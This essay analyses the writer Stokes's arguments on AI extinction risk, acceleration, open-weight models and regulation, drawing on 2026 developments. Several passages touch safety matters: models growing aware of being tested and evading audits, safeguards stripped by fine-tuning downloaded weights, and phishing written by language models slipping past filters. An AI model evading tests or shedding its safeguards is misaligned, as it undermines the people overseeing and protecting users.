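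The comparison with nuclear weapons irritates him most. He half-seriously proposes "Stokes's Law": as an online discussion of AI safety grows longer, the probability of such a comparison approaches 1. He modeled it on Godwin's law, the same claim about comparisons with Hitler.

This may well be true of Twitter, but a common comparison can still be apt. Stokes himself makes a nuclear comparison when he names his camp after Chernobyl, and a commenter under the essay likens Yudkowsky's alarm to the panic that led people to abandon nuclear power. Stokes gives a better answer to the bomb analogy when he argues with the x-risker that the chatbot's plan for a bank robbery wouldn't work. That claim is about what models could do in early 2023, so it needs to be checked again as models get stronger.

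The reader who defended worrying about extinction was a convinced Chernobylist, and put the loss at "literally a million Chernobyls at a conservative estimate". By that estimate, a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction is as bad, in expectation, as a hundred certain Chernobyls. An outcome isn't unlikely just because we can't picture it clearly.

Apollo belongs in the same calculation, however. About 60 million people die each year, so if a benevolent machine would end death as soon as it arrived, a six-month delay would lead to about 30 million deaths. In a world of eight billion people, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points, counting only people now alive. If the machine's benefits were smaller, a smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay. The two imagined gods therefore don't cancel out, and the argument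 depends on how much a delay would improve safety, which neither Stokes nor the reader estimates.

The case for limits also depends less on imagination now. Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing models to get worse as perplexity falls, and models to become more aware that they are being tested or trained. Researchers can look for both effects in existing models, and anyone who finds them can argue for limits without imagining a god of either kind.

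### Keep building

Stokes devotes only one sentence of the March essay to his plan to keep building AI and to use it against the disorder it creates. He made a fuller case in April 2023 in *Open the AI Doors*, an essay for City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. The essay opens with White House reporters laughing at a question about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone will die. Stokes didn't laugh, because he worried that such warnings might lead America to halt a technology with immense potential.

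He argues that a pause would not prevent disruption, because programmers were nowhere near exhausting what existing models could do, a gap researchers call a capability overhang. He also thinks a global pause is impossible, since no institution could get every government to agree and international cooperation was declining. He concludes that AI will advance somewhere, and that the main safety question is "Who gets there first—us, or our rivals?"

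The overhang is also a reason to think the pause would have held builders back less than Stokes suggests. If existing models have years of undiscovered uses, builders would have had plenty to do during six months without a larger one.

Stokes was right about how hard coordination would be. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among AI's builders that progress may soon have to slow, but also the same obstacle he saw, that no lab can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. While Stokes had treated the lack of an international framework as fixed, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took this obstacle as a reason to seek an agreement, and signed a petition urging Washington to back a framework that could slow development.

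Stokes's argument about rivals works only if whoever builds the most powerful AI can control it, and he gives a reason to doubt that in the same essay. He writes that an artificial superintelligence might value human flourishing or might decide that people are more trouble than they're worth, and that a rigorous way to characterize superintelligence would give us "some hope of answering that question before booting up such a machine". If nobody can answer it, an American machine is no safer than a Chinese one. The pause letter's signatories reasoned very similarly, since they wanted confidence in the effects of powerful systems before anyone developed them.

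Using AI to contain AI's accidents makes more sense for the dangers Stokes takes most seriously. One of his examples is a medical model that gets drug interactions wrong. If it misses one dangerous combination in a hundred, a hospital could add a second model with the same error rate. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous combination in 10,000 gets past both. If both learned from the same flawed data and miss the same combinations, one in a hundred still gets through, and the staff may trust the answer more than before. So the remedy depends on using models that make different mistakes, and on someone testing whether they do. The hospital must also install the second model before the first has hurt many people, and faster development by itself doesn't ensure that.

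Stokes calls himself an effective accelerationist, but his reasons differ from those of the movement's founders. The pseudonymous Beff Jezos, later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, and a co-author set out the movement's principles in 2022. They argue from thermodynamics that life and civilization spread because they are good at capturing and using energy, and that people should go along with this tendency by building larger and more intelligent civilizations. They see technology and markets as a single process that nobody can stop, and have no special attachment to biological intelligence.

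Stokes also concludes that people should build faster and believes that nobody can stop AI, but he does not base his case on physics. In City Journal he describes the hope that AI will make humanity "an immortal, star-spanning species" as extreme optimism, and contrasts it with his own moderate concern about industrial accidents. He wants America to win, a preference that does not follow from the laws of thermodynamics. In these essays he is optimistic about improving human lives, and he gives no sign that he would be content for machines to replace people.

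He was still trying to win over sceptics in 2025. *Be Not Afraid: Gods, Monsters, and Generative AI*, which he wrote with Fredrickson about their Wyoming talk, opens with the two of them handing out "AI whitepills", internet slang for reasons to be hopeful. Their audience included "not a few Uncle Ted fans", meaning admirers of Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with mail bombs in a campaign against industrial technology.

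Some of Stokes's opponents share his general faith in technology, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 that the accelerationist view was overwhelmingly correct on essentially every other issue, and that he was drawn to it even on AI. He makes an exception for AI because he predicts that more capable systems could destroy everything of value.

### What follows from not knowing

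In the subtitle of his September 2025 post *Why I Am Agnostic About AGI & ASI*, Stokes writes that nobody, himself included, can tell whether AGI or ASI (artificial superintelligence) is possible or when it might arrive. He adds that he therefore doesn't tend to get worked up about it.

He sounded less agnostic in 2023. In the postscript to his March essay, he thought GPT-5 might "rocket all the way" towards something much more like a superhuman AGI. In April he wrote that one or more models seemed close to outdoing the best mathematicians at inventing new mathematics. That was premature for the models of the day, but OpenAI's model at 0.76 later began to do what he described, far better than his agnosticism in 2025 would have led readers to expect.

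In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz argues that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what it will be able to do. He distinguishes people who take seriously what AI already does, those who expect it to do much more, and those who expect it to outdo people at almost everything within their lifetimes. Stokes clearly takes today's AI seriously and suspends judgment on the rest. That is a respectable position, but it doesn't settle how calm he should be. Someone who doesn't know whether AGI is possible can't treat its probability as zero, and even a small probability matters a lot in the million Chernobyls calculation.

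The economist Tyler Cowen had already used "radical agnosticism" to argue for building more advanced AI, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #5*. Cowen added that disruption was coming anyway and that China had to be considered, the same two points Stokes used in City Journal. The argument depends on those points, because ignorance of where AI leads is no better a reason to speed up than to slow down. The choice also depends on how much people would lose by waiting, and on whether they could recover from most accidents or a single mistake could be final.

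Agnosticism about superintelligence counts against anyone who is certain of doom, which is how Stokes first defined the x-riskers. It also counts against his own warning about rivals. If nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, Stokes can't know that America is in a race to build it, and the case for acceleration has to rest on the ordinary uses of the models people already have.

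## His objections to AI regulation and his defence of decentralized AI

Stokes thinks a great deal of money depends on whether the models people already have run on a large company's servers or on hardware that somebody else controls. He argues this in *Regulating AI won't protect Americans; it's about Big Tech having a monopoly*, an undated article on Blaze Media's site. He quotes an interview with Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, by Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery. Thompson dates the conversation to February 2023 in the introduction to *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Stokes's article can't be older than that, so the period covered by its five-year forecast ends in February 2028 at the earliest.

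Scott and Altman told Thompson they did not yet know how AI search would make money, but were sure they would find a way. Stokes points out that they assumed users would type their questions into a box on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could then collect a fee from advertisers who wanted to reach those users, or the users could pay Microsoft directly. Both plans fail if people can download an app that answers from Wikipedia and Reddit, or put their questions to a newspaper's own model. Stokes calls this decentralized AI, meaning many independently run models instead of a few services hosted by large companies. He concludes that the incumbents "will first have to kill" it before any business model can work.

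### Whether three gigabytes is enough

Stokes cites the image generator Stable Diffusion as evidence that small models could be good enough. Its developers trained it on 240 terabytes of images, and its model file takes up 2.5 to 4.5 gigabytes, depending on the version. From this he guesses that a model of about 3 gigabytes, the size of a large mobile game, might answer 75 percent of people's everyday questions.

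The training images were between 53,000 and 96,000 times larger than the model file. No method of storing pictures comes near that ratio. If the average image took up 100 kilobytes, there were 2.4 billion of them, and the model has one or two bytes for each, enough for a letter or two of text. It therefore can't contain copies of more than a tiny fraction of them. It mostly keeps what many pictures have in common, such as how light falls on a face.

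That works for images because a picture of a horse only has to be plausible, whereas the date of a treaty has to be correct. Facts also have much less in common than horses do, so the ratio for pictures is weak evidence of how many facts fit into 3 GB, and Stokes gives no other basis for the 75 percent. He admits that the models make things up and expects this to improve. Until it does, someone who asks 20 questions and gets 15 right answers may not know which five are wrong.

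This weakens his arithmetic more than his proposal, because he also imagines apps that fetch fresh data from the sites they draw on, and a model doesn't need to have memorized an article that is already in its context.

Changes in hardware and software have also strengthened his case. Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, so a 3 GB file can hold six billion parameters at four bits each, compared with 1.5 billion at sixteen. Sokhansanj (2025), in *AI Goes Off the Grid*, found that the best models an enthusiast could run at home were only a few months behind the leading hosted ones in a popular ranking based on users' votes. Two of his examples, the versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 that he charts, have 27 and 32 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, they would need about 14 and 16 GB, roughly five times Stokes's 3 GB, so they suit a good desktop computer better than a phone.

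Gemma also counts against the motive Stokes describes, since Google makes it. Microsoft has released small downloadable models too, under the name Phi. The two companies were supposed to stop decentralized AI before it could develop, yet both have given away models that support it. They may have been willing to do so because their strongest models stayed on their own servers, and a free small model attracts developers without replacing the product they sell. If that is the reason, they can make money without killing decentralized AI.

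### The ban that didn't come

Stokes expected opponents of decentralized AI to get model files treated like pirated films or the plans for 3D-printed guns. He listed four grounds they might use: developers had trained the models on copyrighted data, users could coax hate speech out of them, they would vastly increase disinformation, and people would use image models to make fake pornography of real people, many of them children. This would not require legislation, because Google Play, Apple's app stores, Amazon Web Services and the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare could agree among themselves that the files were a threat and refuse to carry them.

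Such an agreement could stop ordinary users, since most of them give up when an app isn't in the store, but a professional spammer would get the file somewhere else. Of the four grounds, copyright fits this account least well because it applies equally to hosted models, although a large company can more easily afford licences. The other three do favour hosted services, since a company that runs the model can watch for abuse and refuse to help with it.

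He predicted that in five years people would still be running "all of our queries" on Big Tech's servers, and that the platforms would succeed in treating unauthorized model files as contraband. The second prediction looks wrong, with more than a year to go. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use was hard to track. That month Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, was still asking what a ban on such models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

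The first half is more accurate. Most people still reach AI through a few hosted services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but this happened without a ban on the alternative. The AI Now Institute's *Large-Scale AI Models* argued in 2023 that large technology firms control large models because of the computing power and data they require. Even a free model can need expensive hardware. DeepSeek's R1 runs on several servers in a data centre, as Sokhansanj notes, so most people who use it have to go through a hosted service. That host can be a small American firm rather than DeepSeek, however. Stokes's article conflates independence from the largest companies with independence from servers altogether, and open weights have so far provided much more of the first.

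Open weights also don't make the user independent of whoever trains the next model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) break AI into parts, including computing power, data, source code, weights and system prompts, and consider the openness of each separately. Someone who downloads the weights has only one of these parts. The House committee describes China's free distribution of models as a strategy to make other countries dependent, and finds that "the monetization phase has begun". If that's right, a company can centralize power by giving away its model files, a possibility that Stokes's account of 2023 doesn't allow for.

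### Pressure without a law

Stokes was closer to the truth about method. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptics rated highly, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026). American officials then considered regulatory pressure, procurement rules and cybersecurity warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models, according to an Axios report cited in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had not done so by October 2026.

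The pressure needed no new law, much as he foresaw, but it came from the government and targeted Chinese developers rather than downloadable models in general. The grounds had also changed to intellectual property. According to Stout's article, which the International Center for Law & Economics also published, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that releasing a model openly did not excuse taking American intellectual property, and he raised the possibility of sanctions.

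This resembles the copyright argument on Stokes's list, except that the aggrieved owner is a leading AI company instead of an artist. It fits his suspicions better than any of the four grounds he named. Distillation is one of the main ways to make small models good. DeepSeek, for example, used R1's output to improve versions of Llama and Qwen that people could run themselves. A company that stops outsiders from copying its hosted model's reasoning therefore slows some of its free competitors without involving an app store. Zhou reports that Anthropic has begun to do this, partly by preventing users from editing the conversation history in ways that expose the reasoning. Anthropic also has an obvious right to protect its product, and doing so doesn't hurt rivals that train on their own data.

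### Fighting the last war

In *How To Regulate AI, If You Must*, published on 22 June 2023, Stokes turned from predicting a ban to considering how AI should be regulated. He argued that governments would certainly make rules about AI because it is powerful, but that because it is also new, those rules would be of the "fighting the last war" variety and people would mostly regret them. He also saw a rare historical opportunity for the people building AI and writing about it to set the terms of a debate that would last for generations. He was "by and large not a fan" of those who had already started work on the rules.

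The House committee's report is a good example of what he meant. Its chairmen open with "The United States has seen this movie before" and compare Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone carriers kept buying after Congress had called it a threat. Removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. The comparison holds for price and buyers' habits but is weaker on the technology, because a company can run a downloaded model with no connection to its maker and replace it without any work on cell towers. The committee argues more convincingly that such a model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

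Stokes himself relied too heavily on past internet disputes when predicting the attack on open models. He expected it to be based on piracy, pornography, hate speech and disinformation, which people had argued about online for twenty years. These four grounds do not include rivalry with China, which he stressed in City Journal.

Another weakness of his remedy is that he wants builders to shape the rules, yet accuses the largest builders of wanting rules that protect them. Altman was also building AI and setting the terms of the debate. Stokes presumably wants start-up founders and independent developers to do this instead, but they have interests too. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, expect open tools to become the cornerstone of AI development by start-ups and researchers, and they wrote for a16z, a venture-capital firm that profits when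 start-ups do well. Stokes himself sells AI software. Builders know things that legislators need to hear, which is a reason to consult several kinds of them, but their interests are a reason not to trust any of them to draft the rules.

### Spam, and help from the government

A month earlier Stokes had disagreed with two writers who shared most of his outlook, Jon Askonas and the economist Samuel Hammond. He was almost certainly answering American Affairs' *Common Sense on AI*, which the Foundation for American Innovation posted on 21 May 2023. *Common Sense on AI* argues that regulators should distinguish between building ever larger models and spreading existing ones through the economy. Building larger models carries unknown and possibly existential risks, so large training runs should need public declaration and approval. Spreading existing models carries much smaller risks, and faster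 research will deal with most of them.

In one of the article's examples, spammers must use open-source models because OpenAI and similar companies forbid spamming. Open models are several steps behind those companies' models, so defenders have the better tools, and a rule meant to slow everyone would slow only those who obey it. The article then calls for regulation to keep powerful models from "going open source in the first place". It cites Meta's LLaMA, which leaked within a week of its announcement, though Meta meant to share it only with researchers.

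By 24 May Stokes had replied with *AI Will Make Spam Worse* (2023). He endorsed the pair's general approach, particularly their refusal to let fear of an apocalypse justify a global "anti-AI Leviathan". But he objected to some of their recommendations on spam, phishing and disinformation. His title is blunter than anything in their article about which side AI would help.

There are good reasons to agree with the title. A spammer needs only a model that writes well enough to get past a filter and fool a reader. Suppose a filter stops 99.9 percent of a million fraudulent emails, so that 1,000 get through. If AI lets the senders write ten million, and better prose doubles the share that gets through, 20,000 arrive. To get back to 1,000, the filter would have to stop 99.99 percent. Sokhansanj cites research in which phishing emails written by language models got past both rule-based and machine-learning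 filters. This doesn't show that restricting open models would help much, because a model good enough for spam was already in circulation when the argument took place.

The recommendation on open source conflicts directly with Stokes's defence of decentralized AI, but the article's other proposals need not. The article called for the government to build a supercomputing cluster where researchers could study the inner workings of large models, partly as insurance against one company gaining too much power. On 30 June 2023, Stokes's newsletter ran a post with a title in the same spirit, *To De-Risk AI, The Government Must Accelerate Knowledge Production*. The home page lists it under Stokes's name, but its subtitle calls it a guest post about risks short of extinction. The argument is therefore the guest's, and we can infer only that Stokes thought it worth publishing.

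### Whom safety rules protect

The best evidence for Stokes's view of the incumbents is what Altman told Congress in May 2023. He appeared to want governments to license foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend, whereas IBM and the European Union preferred rules for particular uses. A licence that cost $5 million would be a negligible expense for OpenAI but could bankrupt a start-up with $10 million in the bank. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* instead attributes the proposal to a fear of models becoming powerful enough to wipe out humanity. Altman could have had that fear and also seen the advantage to OpenAI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes an academic case for regulating the most advanced models to protect public safety, and at least one contributor worked on it while a contractor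 for OpenAI. Readers should know about that connection, but it doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI-education group fast.ai, made a case against licensing that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that centralizing AI in the name of safety is itself dangerous, because large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation. He also argues that open models let more people with more kinds of expertise find and counter threats, as they do in computer security. Instead of licensing, he would regulate high-risk applications.

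Computer security is an imperfect precedent for publishing AI models openly. When someone finds a hole in open-source software, the maintainers publish a repair and users install it. A dangerous ability in a published model can't be repaired this way, because people who want the ability will keep the old file. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from this loss of control and concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. A model refuses a request because training has made a refusal the likely continuation, and anyone with the weights can train it a little further on examples in which it complies. Sometimes changing the hidden instructions that come before a conversation is enough.

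Keeping a model on a company's servers doesn't prevent abuse on its own. Sokhansanj describes a Russian-backed propaganda outlet that increased its daily output of articles 2.4-fold with GPT-3, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. But OpenAI could cut off such a customer once it noticed, and nobody can do that to someone running a downloaded model. The same lack of oversight makes local models valuable to a hospital removing patients' names from radiology reports, or to a lawyer whose client's secrets would otherwise be stored in a provider's logs.

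Much of the dispute depends on which danger a rule is meant to address. Howard prefers to regulate applications, which suits accidents, the danger Stokes worries about most. If a hospital relies on a model that gets drug interactions wrong, a regulator can find the hospital, whether the model is open or not. Stokes can therefore fear accidents and defend open weights without contradicting himself. Application rules do little against an anonymous criminal or someone trying to make a pathogen, and in those cases the only practical time to intervene may be before the model is released.

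How much a release adds to the danger also depends on what stronger systems exist by then. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, and argues that if the large companies learned to control their AI, this lead would limit the threat of a takeover by an open model. Six months might be enough to find and patch the software flaws that an open model could exploit, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine. The same essay gives reason to doubt that safety advocates are trying to destroy open models. A few have proposed policies incompatible with them, but they describe this as collateral damage, and the essay's author would not spend effort on a ban.

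Events in 2026 also contradict the simple claim that safety rules serve incumbents. Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, which like Stokes warns that Washington might ban open models, mentions a government order that barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that an export restriction, apparently in the same episode, forced Anthropic to halt its activities for two weeks before it received limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model. A government can restrict a hosted model by giving orders to the company that runs it. It has no comparable way to withdraw Kimi K3 from people who have already downloaded it, so a clumsy restriction on American laboratories can help the open models that Stokes expected regulators to suppress.

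A bill proposed by the members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would test both sides of his argument. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, private verifiers would have to check the most powerful models, monitor their risks continuously and report to a federal centre at least twice a year. An attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier considered too dangerous. A 3 GB model that answers questions about recipes would be far too weak to fall under these rules. An American company that wanted to publish the weights of a model as strong as the best hosted ones would have more trouble complying, because no verifier could see what people did with the model after its release. Whether the bill protected incumbents would depend largely on whether a thorough test before publication could replace continuous monitoring.
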